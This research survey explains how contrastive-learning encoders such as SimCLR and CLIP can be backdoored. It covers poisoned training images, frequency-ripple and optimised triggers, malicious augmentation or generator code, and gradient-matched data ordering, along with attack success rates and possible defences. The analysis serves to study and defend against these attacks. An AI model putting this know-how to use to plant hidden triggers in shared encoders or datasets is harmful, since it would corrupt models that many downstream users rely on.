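# Attack surfaces in contrastive learning: data augmentations, positive pairs, negative samples and shared encoders

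## How does contrastive learning work, and where can an attacker enter its pipeline?

Contrastive learning trains a neural network, called an encoder, on unlabelled data. The encoder turns each input into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Training pulls the vectors of matched inputs together and pushes the vectors of other inputs apart. The matches come from the data itself. For example, a matched pair can be two crops of one photograph, or a photograph and its caption from a web page. After training, other people reuse the encoder for their own tasks, such as classifying photographs.

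Contrastive learning doesn't require people to label the data, and its security problem starts with that missing step. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that large training sets are collected from the internet without human review, so anyone who can post a picture may be able to add training data. People also share trained encoders, so someone who tampers with one may affect many later classifiers that rely on its features, including those built by people who had no part in the training.

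### One image through the pipeline

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) reduced the pipeline to a few parts, under the name SimCLR, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. Suppose a photograph of a dog is in the current batch, the group of images the program processes in one training step. The program makes two views of the photograph. For each view, it cuts out a random patch, resizes it, sometimes flips it, distorts its colours and blurs it. These random changes are called augmentations. One view might show the dog's head in a greenish tint, and the other its back and some grass. The two views form a positive pair.

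The encoder, here a standard image network called ResNet-50, turns each view into a vector of 2,048 numbers. A small second network, the projection head, compresses each vector to 128 numbers. The program uses these shorter vectors to compute a loss, a single number that is low when the two views of the dog are close together and other images are far from them. It then adjusts the weights of both networks to lower the loss and moves on to the next batch.

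After training, Chen and colleagues discard the projection head and keep the encoder. To test the encoder, they freeze its weights and train a linear classifier on its features, using labels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, their best such classifier put 76.5% of the test images in the right class, matching a ResNet-50 trained with labels from the start. A downstream classifier receives only the feature vector, so if a frozen encoder gives a dog and a lorry nearly the same vector, the classifier has almost no information to separate them.

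### The InfoNCE loss

Aaron van den Oord, Yazhe Li and Oriol Vinyals introduced the standard loss, InfoNCE, in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It turns training into a multiple-choice problem: given one view, pick out its partner from a line-up in which all the other items are negatives. For one positive and K negatives, He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, use a form equivalent to this:

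$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_{+}/\tau}}{e^{s_{+}/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_{i}/\tau}}$$

Here s₊ is the similarity between the input and its positive, and each sᵢ is the similarity between the input and one negative. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. The temperature τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity, and the logarithm is natural.

Say the two views of the dog have a similarity of 0.9, three negatives each have a similarity of 0.1 to the first view, and the temperature is 0.5. Dividing by the temperature gives 1.8 for the positive and 0.2 for each negative. The exponentials are about 6.05 and 1.22, so the fraction is 6.05 / (6.05 + 3 × 1.22), or 0.623, and the loss is about 0.47. An encoder that gave the positive a similarity of 0.1, the same as the negatives, would do no better than a random guess among four, and its loss would be 1.39.

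If one of the three negatives is instead another photograph of the same breed, with a similarity of 0.9, the fraction drops to 0.416 and the loss rises to 0.88, even though the dog's own two views match as well as before. According to the gradient that Chen and colleagues give for this loss, the next training step pushes the input away from each negative in proportion to that negative's share of the denominator. The lookalike's share is 0.416 and each of the other two has about 0.084, so the push away from the lookalike is roughly five times as strong. A few well-placed items can therefore influence training more than their number suggests.

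According to *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, the score that minimises InfoNCE estimates the ratio of how often two items occur as a pair to how often they would by chance. The same paper interprets the loss as a bound on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Their modified loss estimates it accurately but did not improve downstream performance, so they conclude that the benefit comes from learning the ratios. An attacker can exploit this by planting pairs, which changes how often items occur together and therefore the ratios the encoder learns.

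The loss also doesn't depend on why two views match. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained with a single type of augmentation could identify positive pairs almost perfectly and still learn poor features. They suspect the model relied on colour histograms, because patches of one photograph tend to share their colours, and colour alone is enough to distinguish one image from another. Kaiming He and colleagues found a different shortcut. Batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics of the whole batch, apparently carried information between items in the batch, and the model reached a low loss without learning good features. Both shortcuts were accidental, but an attacker can deliberately create the same kind of easy match by putting a trigger in both views of an image.

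### How the main designs differ

Every design needs a way to prevent collapse, the useless solution in which the encoder gives every input the same vector. Negative samples are one way, and the designs differ mostly in where they get negatives or how they prevent collapse without them.

SimCLR takes its negatives from the rest of the batch. A batch of N images yields 2N views, and each view has one positive and 2(N − 1) negatives, or 16,382 negatives at a batch size of 8,192. MoCo, designed by He and colleagues, takes its negatives from a queue of feature vectors from recent batches, so their number does not depend on the batch size. A second encoder computes the queued vectors, and its weights slowly follow those of the first, which keeps old and new vectors comparable.

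Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) introduced BYOL, which uses no negative samples, in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*. One network learns to predict the features that a second network computes from the other view, and the second network's weights are a slow moving average of the first's. In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2020) introduced SimSiam, which also removes the slow-moving copy and sends both views through the same encoder. SimSiam avoids collapse with a stop-gradient, which treats one of the two outputs as a constant in each half of the loss. A linear classifier on the features reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet with the stop-gradient and 0.1%, the level of chance, without it.

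In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. An image and its own caption form a positive pair, and the other 32,767 captions in the batch of 32,768 are the negatives. A random crop was the only augmentation. CLIP can also classify images without a downstream classifier. In this zero-shot classification, the user writes a short description of each class, and CLIP assigns an image to the class whose description has the vector most similar to the image's.

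What an attacker can manipulate depends on the training method. BYOL and SimSiam use no negative samples, so an attacker can't tamper with them, but both methods build positive pairs much as SimCLR does. CLIP takes its image-text pairs from web pages, where an outsider can write the text.

### Backdoors, and why the attacker has to hope

Poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what a model learns, and the poisoning rate is the share of the data that the attacker controls in this way. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger. Carlini and Terzis's trigger was a checkerboard patch of 16 by 16 pixels on images of 224 by 224, about half a percent of the area. The attacker wants the model to assign any image with the patch to a chosen target class. Targeted poisoning aims only to make the model misclassify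 one particular test image.

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the result the attacker wants, and by clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attacker needs a high ASR and unchanged clean accuracy, because a visible loss of accuracy would make the victim suspicious. Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on three million captioned images and reached an ASR of 50% in zero-shot classification with a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or 300 images. None of their poisoned or backdoored models had a statistically significant loss of zero-shot accuracy.

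In supervised training, an attacker can put the wrong label on a triggered image, and the model learns the link between trigger and label directly. Contrastive training uses no class labels, so the attacker can only try to control an image's feature vector and then, as Carlini and Terzis write, "hope" that a classifier outside the attacker's control assigns it to the wrong class. For this to happen, the encoder must give triggered images similar vectors whatever else they show, and those vectors must lie near the vectors of the target class. Someone must then build a classifier that includes the target class and assigns the triggered images to it.

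The same experiments suggest how far each of these conditions holds. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, two images with the trigger had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs. The likelihood that two images belong to the same class rose steeply with their similarity. So the trigger gathered unrelated images in one region of the feature space. The last condition held less reliably. A backdoor could work in zero-shot classification but fail when Carlini and Terzis trained a linear classifier on the features, and they did not explain the difference.

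*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) assumes an attacker who improves their odds by collecting a small reference set of images from the target class and using it to guide the poisoning. This attacker must still guess which classes the victim will care about. Even the attacker in *DSBA* (2026), who trains and supplies the encoder and fully controls its architecture and training, does not know the downstream tasks.

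### Four points of attack and two kinds of access

*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, January 2026), a review, lists four attack surfaces in one sentence without developing them: augmentations, the construction of positive pairs, the choice of negatives, and the encoders shared in federated learning. In federated learning, each participant trains on private data and a server combines the results. The list fits the pipeline well. Augmentations determine which pixels reach the encoder. Pair construction determines which similarity goes into the numerator of InfoNCE, and the choice of negatives determines the remaining terms in the denominator. A federated participant influences the encoder weights used to compute all of these similarities.

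The review is less reliable on details. It groups SimCLR with designs that use a memory bank, a store of past features, although Chen and colleagues say SimCLR doesn't need one. Its comparison table lists an attack success rate above 90% for Carlini and Terzis, but their headline result is 50% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%. It also describes downstream classifiers as inheriting the backdoor, without mentioning the linear classifiers that didn't.

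Pair construction is open to attack because the usual rule ignores what the images show. *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning* (Ji, Deng and colleagues, 2021) states this rule formally. The positive for a view is the other view of the same image, and all views of all other images are negatives. With labels, a program can instead treat images of the same class as positives and images of other classes as negatives. Without labels, photos of two dogs in the same batch count as negatives for each other (false negatives), and two crops of a doctored image count as a positive pair even if one shows a trigger and the other an unrelated object.

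How an attacker can exploit contrastive learning depends on which parts of the pipeline they can access. Recent work on attacks and defences mostly distinguishes two cases. In the first, which *DEFUSE* (2026) calls data poisoning, the attacker injects data into the unlabelled training set and knows only that the victim uses self-supervised learning, the family of label-free methods that includes contrastive learning. In the second, training manipulation, the attacker controls the data, architecture and training pipeline, then publishes the finished model or delivers it to a customer. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) divides earlier attacks similarly. PoisonedEncoder and the attack by Saha and colleagues poison the unlabelled data, while BadEncoder changes the encoder's weights directly.

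The same division applies to image-caption training. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) assumes the attacker can only inject image-caption pairs, and contrasts this with attacks that modify the training process. *BadCLIP++* (2026) considers both and regards poisoning the data as more realistic, because web-scale datasets are hard to clean.

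A data-only attacker has to anticipate what each stage will do with an image, including where a crop may fall, which colours will change and which other images may be in the batch. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* assumes an attacker of this kind, who doesn't know the architecture, the contrastive method or the training settings and can poison at most 0.5% of the data. Even 0.5% can be a lot of images, since it allows about 6,400 on ImageNet and would allow two million on a dataset the size of CLIP's.

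The other kind of attacker controls at least one stage and can change what it does. At the extreme, the attacker controls all of training. Someone who maintains an image-loading library or runs one client in a federated project controls a single stage and may not control the others. The access listed in the table below follows from how each stage works.

| Stage | What a data-only attacker needs | What an attacker who controls the stage needs |
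|---|---|---|
| Augmentations | Images whose trigger remains usable after random crops and colour changes, and a fair guess at which changes the victim applies | Write access to the augmentation or data-loading code; the stored images can stay clean |
| Positive pairs | For image-only training, images whose crops join trigger and target; for image-caption training, the ability to publish an image with a chosen caption | Control of the rule or code that decides which items form a pair |
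| Negatives | Images likely to meet the target class in a batch or queue, with no control over when they do; no opening in BYOL or SimSiam | Control of batch composition, of the sampling rule or of the queue |
| Shared encoder in federated training | A way to get poisoned data into an honest participant's local collection | Control of at least one participant, and so of the updates it sends, or of the server |

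A single poisoned image in SimCLR passes through several of these stages in one training step. The program crops and recolours it to make two views, treats those views as a positive pair, and uses both as negatives for every other image in the batch. An attacker who can only change the data must design the image for all of these uses, and an image that works well as a positive may weaken the attack as a negative. Malicious loading code avoids much of this difficulty, and inspecting the stored dataset would not reveal it.

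An ASR therefore means little unless we know what access the attack requires. *DSBA* acknowledges that its attack applies only when customers take an encoder from an untrusted source. Its success rate does not measure the danger to a laboratory that trains its own encoder on scraped images, where the attacker may control only a few hundred of those images.

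## Why do some planted triggers survive random augmentation?

The encoder receives only augmented views of a poisoned image, so a trigger can influence training only if enough of it remains in those views.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) used a trigger that cropping often removes. They worked with ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 1,300 training images per class. They chose a target class, such as Rottweilers, and pasted a coloured square of 50 by 50 pixels at a random place on half of its training images, which poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5% of the dataset. They trained an encoder on the poisoned dataset, then trained a linear classifier on the encoder's features using clean labelled images. For testing, they pasted the square on every test image.

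The classifier now assigned many images of other classes to the target class. Over ten pairings of a target class with a trigger, these false positives averaged 461 for MoCo v2, 1,442 for BYOL and 830 for MSF, a method related to BYOL that also pulls an image towards its nearest neighbours. Encoders trained on clean data gave between 13 and 23 false positives on the same patched images. The test set has 4,950 images outside the target class, so the averages correspond to ASRs of about 9%, 29% and 17%. Accuracy on clean images did not fall.

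Results varied widely between pairings of trigger and target class. With BYOL, the attack produced 289 false positives when the target was a vacuum cleaner and 3,682 when it was a gas mask. Each class had its own trigger, so the experiment doesn't show whether the class or the trigger caused the difference.

Cropping explains part of the weakness, because a poisoned image whose crops both miss the patch acts as an ordinary clean image. In *Demystifying Self-supervised Trojan Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) reran the attack with a patch of 5 by 5 pixels on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. Suppose each view of such an image is a random crop of 23 by 23 pixels, about half the image. Both views then contain the whole patch about 31% of the time, exactly one does about 29% of the time, and neither does about 40% of the time. With crops of 14 by 14 pixels,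 about a fifth of the image, both views contain the whole patch only about 2% of the time.

The two groups disagree about which pairs make the attack work. According to Li and colleagues, it needs one view with the patch and one without, so that training pulls the patch towards an unpatched view of the target class. Saha and colleagues had already tested this idea on MoCo v2 by allowing the patch in only one view of each poisoned image, and the average number of false positives fell from 461 to 52. The attack therefore seems to depend mainly on pairs in which both views show the patch.

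Their explanation is that the patch looks almost the same in both views, so the encoder can easily match them by detecting it. Since the patch appears only on the target class, the encoder learns it as part of that class's appearance. When they instead put the patch on a random 5% of the training images, across all classes, accuracy on patched images was only about five points lower than with a clean encoder. That result fits their explanation, because a patch that appears on every class does not help the encoder identify any one of them.

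### A trigger that covers the whole image

Li and colleagues designed a trigger to survive cropping by covering the whole image. Their attack, CTRL, adds a faint repeating ripple by strengthening certain high frequencies in the image's colour channels. It leaves the brightness channel alone because people notice changes in brightness more easily. The attacker needs some images of the target class but does not need to know the encoder or the training method. Any reasonably large crop contains the ripple, so both views usually show it. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) calls this "symmetric alignment" and says the trigger comes to look like a feature of the target class.

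Covering the whole image is not enough. When Li and colleagues replaced the ripple with random noise of the same overall strength, the ASR on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR fell from 85.3% to 10.7%, about chance for ten classes. This is probably because two crops of random noise differ, while two crops of a repeating pattern look much the same.

The published figures for the patch attack conflict. Li and colleagues report ASRs of about 11% on CIFAR-10 for a patch they describe as randomly placed. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists 33.2% to 53.1% for a randomly placed patch and gives the low figures for a patch fixed in the lower-right corner. The table below shows both sets, all at a 1% poisoning rate.

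| Dataset and attack | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CTRL | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10, patch, according to Li and colleagues | 10.5% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, random patch, according to Zhang and colleagues | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-100, CTRL | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-100, CTRL | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |

CTRL does better in both comparisons, but the size of its lead depends on which patch figures are right. With BYOL, the lead is either about 51 points or about 16.

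The share of the target class that a 1% poisoning rate represents also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, a tenth of the number in the target class. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images split among 100 classes, so 500 images equals the size of a whole class. On ImageNet-100, 1% is again the size of a whole class, but CTRL still reached an attack success rate of only 20% to 39%.

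*Demystifying Self-supervised Trojan Attacks* claims an ASR above 99% in its abstract, the highest in this comparison. The figure comes from a separate experiment on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. An attacker can use a faint ripple in the training images and a stronger one when activating the backdoor. By default, Li and colleagues set the strength to 50 in training and 100 at test time. Raising the test-time strength from 50 to 250 increased the ASR from 36% to 99%, so the abstract's figure requires a ripple five times as strong as the one in the training data. The 36% is uncertain, because another experiment in the same paper gives 67.3% at strength 50.

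The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the poisoning rate, the encoder and which images are poisoned. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the ASR was close to 50% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and about 24% at 0.1%. It fell from 85.3% with a ResNet-18 encoder to 38.3% with the smaller ShuffleNet-V2. Poisoning images near the centre of the target class in feature space gave an ASR of 57.1%, lower than poisoning images chosen at random.

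The backdoor can still cause errors when the downstream task has different classes. Li and colleagues trained an encoder on poisoned CIFAR-100 images and then a classifier on CIFAR-10. The classifier correctly labeled 55.7% of clean images and 20.5% of triggered ones. When they reversed the datasets and made trucks the target, the classifier assigned most triggered images to related classes such as buses and pickup trucks.

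### Why matching two views might link the trigger to a class

The encoder can learn to detect the trigger because both views contain it, but this doesn't explain why a lorry with the ripple would get a vector close to those of clean dogs. Li and colleagues offer a derivation that rests on one assumption about how the encoder combines an image with a trigger.

Let x be an image of the target class and r the trigger. The encoder f gives each a vector of length 1. The mixing assumption is that the vector of the triggered image x* is a weighted average of the two:

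$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(r)$$

The weight α is between 0 and 1 and grows with the influence of the trigger. Write x⁺ and r⁺ for the image and trigger as they appear in the other view. The similarity that training tries to increase is then:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f(x_*)^{\mathsf T}f(x_*^+) ={}& (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^{\mathsf T}f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^{\mathsf T}f(r^+) \\
&+ \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^{\mathsf T}f(r^+) + f(r)^{\mathsf T}f(x^+)\right]
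\end{aligned}
$$

The first line compares the image with itself and the trigger with itself. Ordinary training already makes two views of the image similar, and a trigger that augmentation leaves unchanged matches itself perfectly. The second line compares the image with the trigger, and the attacker wants this similarity to rise because that would connect the trigger to the target class.

Suppose α is 0.3. The image-with-image term then has a weight of 0.49 and the trigger-with-trigger term a weight of 0.09, so even with perfect matches the two terms add up to only 0.58. If training brings the total to 0.9, the image and the trigger must have a similarity of at least about 0.76.

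Now put the trigger on a lorry, with dogs as the target class. Li and colleagues assume that unrelated images have a similarity of about 0 on average, so the lorry itself contributes nothing. The trigger contributes 0.3 × 0.76, which raises the expected similarity between the triggered lorry and a clean dog to about 0.23. If ε is the amount by which matched views fall short of perfect similarity, here 0.1, the general lower bound is:

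$$\alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

As α increases, this bound rises and then falls, peaking at α ≈ 0.78 in the example. This suggests that a trigger can be too weak or too strong.

However, the mixing assumption and the requirement that vectors have length 1 together assume the link between trigger and class before training is considered. The average of two different vectors of length 1 is always shorter than 1. The derivation requires the triggered image's vector to have length 1 too, so the image and the trigger must already have the same vector.

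An encoder could avoid this by rescaling the average to length 1. If it does, and the vectors of the dog and the trigger are at right angles (no similarity), two views that preserve both the dog and the trigger can still have identical vectors. Training has then matched the views perfectly without linking the trigger to dogs. A triggered lorry would have something in common with triggered dogs, but the downstream classifier learns from clean dog images. So the algebra shows how the link could form but does not prove that training must create it.

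The experiments support the link more strongly than the algebra does. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which some linear and convolutional models mix features in this way, but their experiments test a consequence of the assumption, not the mixing itself. They added the trigger to 1,000 test images, found each one's 100 nearest neighbours among augmented clean images in feature space, and measured the share that belonged to the target class. As they increased the trigger's strength in both training and testing, this share rose to 100% and then fell back to 0. The ASR followed a similar curve, shifted towards higher strengths. When they trained a supervised model with the same trigger, the ASR rose to about 100% and stayed there.

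In their plots of the feature space for the model trained with labels, triggered images formed a group apart from clean images of the target class, although the classifier gave both the same label. In the plots for the SimCLR encoder, the two groups mixed. These results are good evidence that CTRL moves triggered images into the target class's region. They also fit Saha and colleagues' explanation that the encoder learns the trigger as one more feature of the class.

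### Why invisible triggers from supervised learning fail

A trigger can remain in both views and still have no effect. A slight colour tint, for example, survives any crop. But random colour distortion gives the two views of a photograph different tints. Training rewards the encoder for giving both views the same vector, so it learns to ignore tints, including one an attacker adds.

Zhang and colleagues found this problem with several triggers that people can barely see and that work well in supervised learning. WaNet bends the image slightly, ISSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image, and two others are Instagram colour filters. The experiments used BadEncoder, in which the attacker retrains a finished encoder so that triggered images get vectors close to those of the target class. Even with this control over the encoder's training, the triggers failed most of the time. Across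 six combinations of training and downstream datasets, the average ASR was 10.9% for WaNet and 25.9% and 21.5% for the filters. ISSBA averaged 11.0% in a separate test on an ImageNet encoder.

A short theorem in the same paper covers the extreme case, an encoder that gives every augmented version of an image exactly the same vector. If the trigger is one of those augmentations, adding it can't change the vector, so it can't activate a backdoor. Real encoders only approximate this, but Zhang and colleagues argue that these encoders also learn to ignore changes that merely resemble the augmentations. To support this, the researchers trained a model that started from a SimCLR encoder to distinguish WaNet images from ordinary augmented ones, and it had difficulty doing so.

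CTRL's ripple was also less dependable in these tests, which suggests that a trigger can survive augmentation in one experiment and still be unreliable in others. Its average ASR under BadEncoder was 29.3%, with results from 3.3% to 98.0% depending on the datasets.

INACTIVE, the attack Zhang and colleagues propose, trains a small network to produce the trigger. The training moves triggered images away from augmented images in hue, saturation and brightness, so that the encoder can tell the two apart. It also brings the features of triggered images close to those of the target class, and keeps each triggered image similar to the original so that people don't notice the change. The attacker alternates between improving this network and retraining the encoder.

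INACTIVE reached an average ASR of 99.1% over the same six combinations, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the average for a clean encoder. Without the step that separates the trigger from the augmentations, the ASR fell by 32 to 46 points on the three downstream datasets in that comparison. Without the step that trains the trigger network to steer images towards the target class, the ASR fell to 7–23%. Making the trigger differ from the augmentations therefore helps a great deal, but the attacker must still steer triggered images towards the target.

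This attacker has far more access than someone who posts images online. They retrain the encoder, know which augmentations the original training used, and have example images from the target class. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with CTRL therefore involves two different kinds of attacker.

### Tuning a trigger against simulated training

An attacker who controls only the training data can't retrain the victim's encoder, but they can develop a trigger using an encoder of their own. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) takes this approach. It reports that during contrastive training, augmentation can damage the trigger pattern, and the pressure to spread images out in feature space can break the link between the trigger and the target class.

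The method has two levels, one nested inside the other. The inner level trains a stand-in encoder on data that contains the current trigger. The outer level adjusts the trigger so that triggered images stay close to the target class in that encoder's feature space. Repeating this process favours triggers that survive the training. The attack depends on how closely the victim's training resembles the simulation, but according to the paper, the triggers transfer to different training settings.

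Zhang and colleagues list ASRs for this attack of 91.3% with SimCLR, 94.8% with BYOL and 84.6% with SimSiam on CIFAR-10. These are all higher than CTRL's, but the encoders in the bi-level rows also have a higher clean accuracy, about 90% compared with 80% to 82% for CTRL, so the training probably differed in more than the trigger.

Li and colleagues had tried to tune CTRL's trigger two years earlier, both by alternating between adjusting the trigger and training the encoder and by tuning a trigger against an already trained encoder. The ASR did not improve, and it dropped to 0 late in training. They suspect that the tuned trigger made the two views easier to match without bringing triggered images closer to the target class. The bi-level method optimises for that closeness directly, which may be why it succeeded.

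### Contrastive clustering and graphs

Backdoors can also affect models that sort images into groups without labels. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn features and groups at the same time. These models are trained to give two views of an image similar vectors and the same group assignment. If a trigger remains in both views, both training objectives can therefore strengthen the model's response to it.

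During training, the attacker can only change the images, and the model learns to link a trigger to one group. At test time, the attacker puts that trigger on an image that belongs in another group. The attacker no longer has to rely on a later classifier including the target class, because the model assigns images to groups itself. "Hidden" in the paper's title means that the model behaves normally on clean images, though the trigger may be visible.

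Zhou and colleagues report substantial damage to the grouping of triggered images on three datasets, varying in size by dataset. Their attack can also count as successful if it scatters images or merges unrelated groups, which is easier than sending every image to one chosen class, so their results are not directly comparable with CTRL's ASR.

There is less evidence for graphs, such as networks of linked web pages. Kuniyilh and Machacy cite backdoors in graph contrastive learning as a sign that the weakness extends beyond images. Graph augmentations typically remove nodes or links, so a trigger would have to survive those deletions. The results for crops and colour changes cannot show how often that happens.

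### Can different augmentations protect the trainer?

If a trigger has to survive augmentation, changing the augmentations is an obvious defence. Li and colleagues reran CTRL on CIFAR-10, removing one augmentation at a time. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Augmentations in training | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80.5% / 85.3% | 82.2% / 61.9% | 82.0% / 74.9% |
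| No random cropping | 55.9% / 11.6% | 34.9% / 16.3% | 10.3% / 25.9% |
| No flips | 81.3% / 53.4% | 81.8% / 47.3% | 80.6% / 50.7% |
| No colour distortion | 74.6% / 18.3% | 77.2% / 10.4% | 74.4% / 11.9% |
| No greyscale conversion | 74.6% / 99.8% | 75.4% / 26.6% | 74.9% / 12.2% |

Removing cropping nearly stops CTRL, although its trigger was designed to survive crops. According to the paper, strong augmentations determine how the encoder groups images of the same class, and without them the target class has no compact region for the triggered images to join. But removing cropping also cuts SimSiam's accuracy on clean images to 10.3%, about the level of random guessing.

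Removing colour distortion is a more realistic choice. It lowers the ASR to between 10% and 18% and reduces clean accuracy by 5 to 8 points. Removing flips barely affects clean accuracy, but the attack still succeeds about half the time.

The effect of greyscale conversion is harder to explain. Converting a view to greyscale removes its colour channels, and CTRL's ripple with them. The usual settings convert 20% of views, so both views in a pair keep their colour 64% of the time. Without the conversion, more pairs contain the ripple, and SimCLR's ASR rises to 99.8%, but the ASR for BYOL and SimSiam falls sharply. A trainer therefore could not safely assume that the result for one method applies to another.

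The attacker in these tests also doesn't adapt when the augmentations change. CTRL's trigger stayed the same, but someone using the bi-level method could repeat the simulation with the new settings. Weaker augmentation might even help the patch attack, because Saha and colleagues found that the patch needs to appear in both views, and without cropping it always would.

Strengthening the augmentation with smaller crops would exclude a patch more often, but each crop would still contain a ripple that covers the whole image. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues suggests adding augmentations that resemble the likely trigger, so that the encoder learns to ignore it. The trainer would have to guess the trigger, and the encoder might lose useful information. Converting every image to greyscale, for instance, would remove CTRL's ripple but also the colours that help distinguish some classes. Any such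 defence also relies on augmentation code that nobody has tampered with.

People who receive a finished encoder have fewer ways to defend against a backdoor because it is already in the encoder. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the colour values of images while training and using downstream classifiers, but INACTIVE still reached an attack success rate of 91% to 100%.

A trainer could instead choose a method that does not match augmented views. Saha and colleagues tested Jigsaw, which learns by reordering pieces of an image, and RotNet, which learns to recognise how far an image has been rotated. The patch attack had little effect on them, with averages of 58 and 63 false positives. But their clean accuracy was only about 20%, compared with 50% to 62% for the methods that match views.

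Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, offered a better compromise. Their average number of false positives rose from 13 to 82, and clean accuracy was about 64%. This test used a different type of network, and Saha and colleagues adjusted the whole network for the downstream task instead of training only a classifier. They could not say whether the training method or this adjustment limited the attack. Li and colleagues found that adjusting the whole network reduced CTRL's ASR from 86.3% to 71.7%, so it gave only modest protection against that attack.

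## What can malicious augmentation or data-loading code do?

Changing the augmentations protects a trainer only if the code applies those changes, and trainers often use other people's augmentation code. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested what a malicious version of that code can do to an image classifier when all the stored images and labels are clean. Their attacker can change each image as it passes through the augmentation function but can't see the victim's model. All their experiments used supervised training.

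### A rotation as the trigger

The simplest attack uses an ordinary augmentation as the trigger. The malicious function picks a random subset of each batch, rotates those images by 45 degrees and changes their labels to class 0. The classifier learns to assign images rotated by that angle to class 0, and the attacker later activates the backdoor by rotating a photograph by the same angle.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% and a clean accuracy of 94.66%, compared with 94.43% without the attack. A clean classifier has an ASR of about 10%, because a tenth of the test images already belong to class 0. On CIFAR-100, the ASR was also 100%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points. A vertical flip was a less effective trigger. Its ASR on CIFAR-100 was 91.94%, and clean accuracy fell by 3.2 points.

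Another variant uses CutMix, an augmentation that combines two images and their labels. Standard CutMix also changes labels, so an altered label is less suspicious. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was above 99%.

### A generator that draws the trigger

Some training programs create extra images with a generative network. One such network, DAGAN, generates a new image of the same class from a real image and random noise. Rance and colleagues trained a DAGAN on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, so that when given a one it sometimes generates a zero with the trigger pattern. The training program keeps the label of the input, so the classifier learns from a triggered zero labelled "one". Someone reading the code would not find the attack, because the malicious behaviour is in the generator's weights and no line of code changes a label.

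This attack damaged clean accuracy far more visibly. When the generator's training data included the trigger for half of the ones, the ASR was 99.65%, but clean accuracy fell from 99.25% to 83.30%. Rance and colleagues also tested Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, which they reduced to 50 classes with 15 training images each. The same setting gave an ASR of 53.33% and reduced clean accuracy from 84.14% to 29.66%. They suspect that the generator struggles because it must recognise the class of its input before it can generate the right image.

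More recent work uses diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) uses them to pass a backdoor to classifiers that train on the generated images. According to the paper, attacks that change labels are ineffective in such pipelines because the label obviously doesn't match the picture, as when a picture of a zero is labeled "one". In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), the attacker avoids this mismatch by adding the trigger only to generated images of the target class. Both papers study attacks on supervised classifiers.

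### Poisoning a model with the order of clean images

The third attack in *Augmentation Backdoors* builds on *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021). In the earlier paper, the attacker controls only which clean images the model receives and when.

At each training step, the program computes a gradient, which determines how much each weight changes and in which direction. The gradient of a batch is an average over its images, so two very different batches can have nearly the same effect on the model. The attacker first makes a poisoned batch, X̂, by putting the trigger on some images and giving them the target label. The victim's model never sees this batch. The attacker then searches the clean data for a batch X whose gradient is as close as possible to that of X̂:

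$$\min_{X}\ \left\lVert \nabla_\theta L(\hat{X}) - \nabla_\theta L(X) \right\rVert^2$$

L is the loss and θ is the model's weights. Shumailov and colleagues sampled 300 random batches and used the best one. An attacker who can't see the victim's model computes the gradients on a surrogate model that they train on the same batches.

They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs (passes through the data) and then fed it ten of these chosen batches. With a flag-like trigger that covers the whole image, the best ASR was 91% for an attacker with access to the model and 68% for one with only a surrogate. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Results varied widely between target classes, with standard deviations of 13 and 19 points. With a trigger of white lines across the top of the image, ASR never exceeded 34%.

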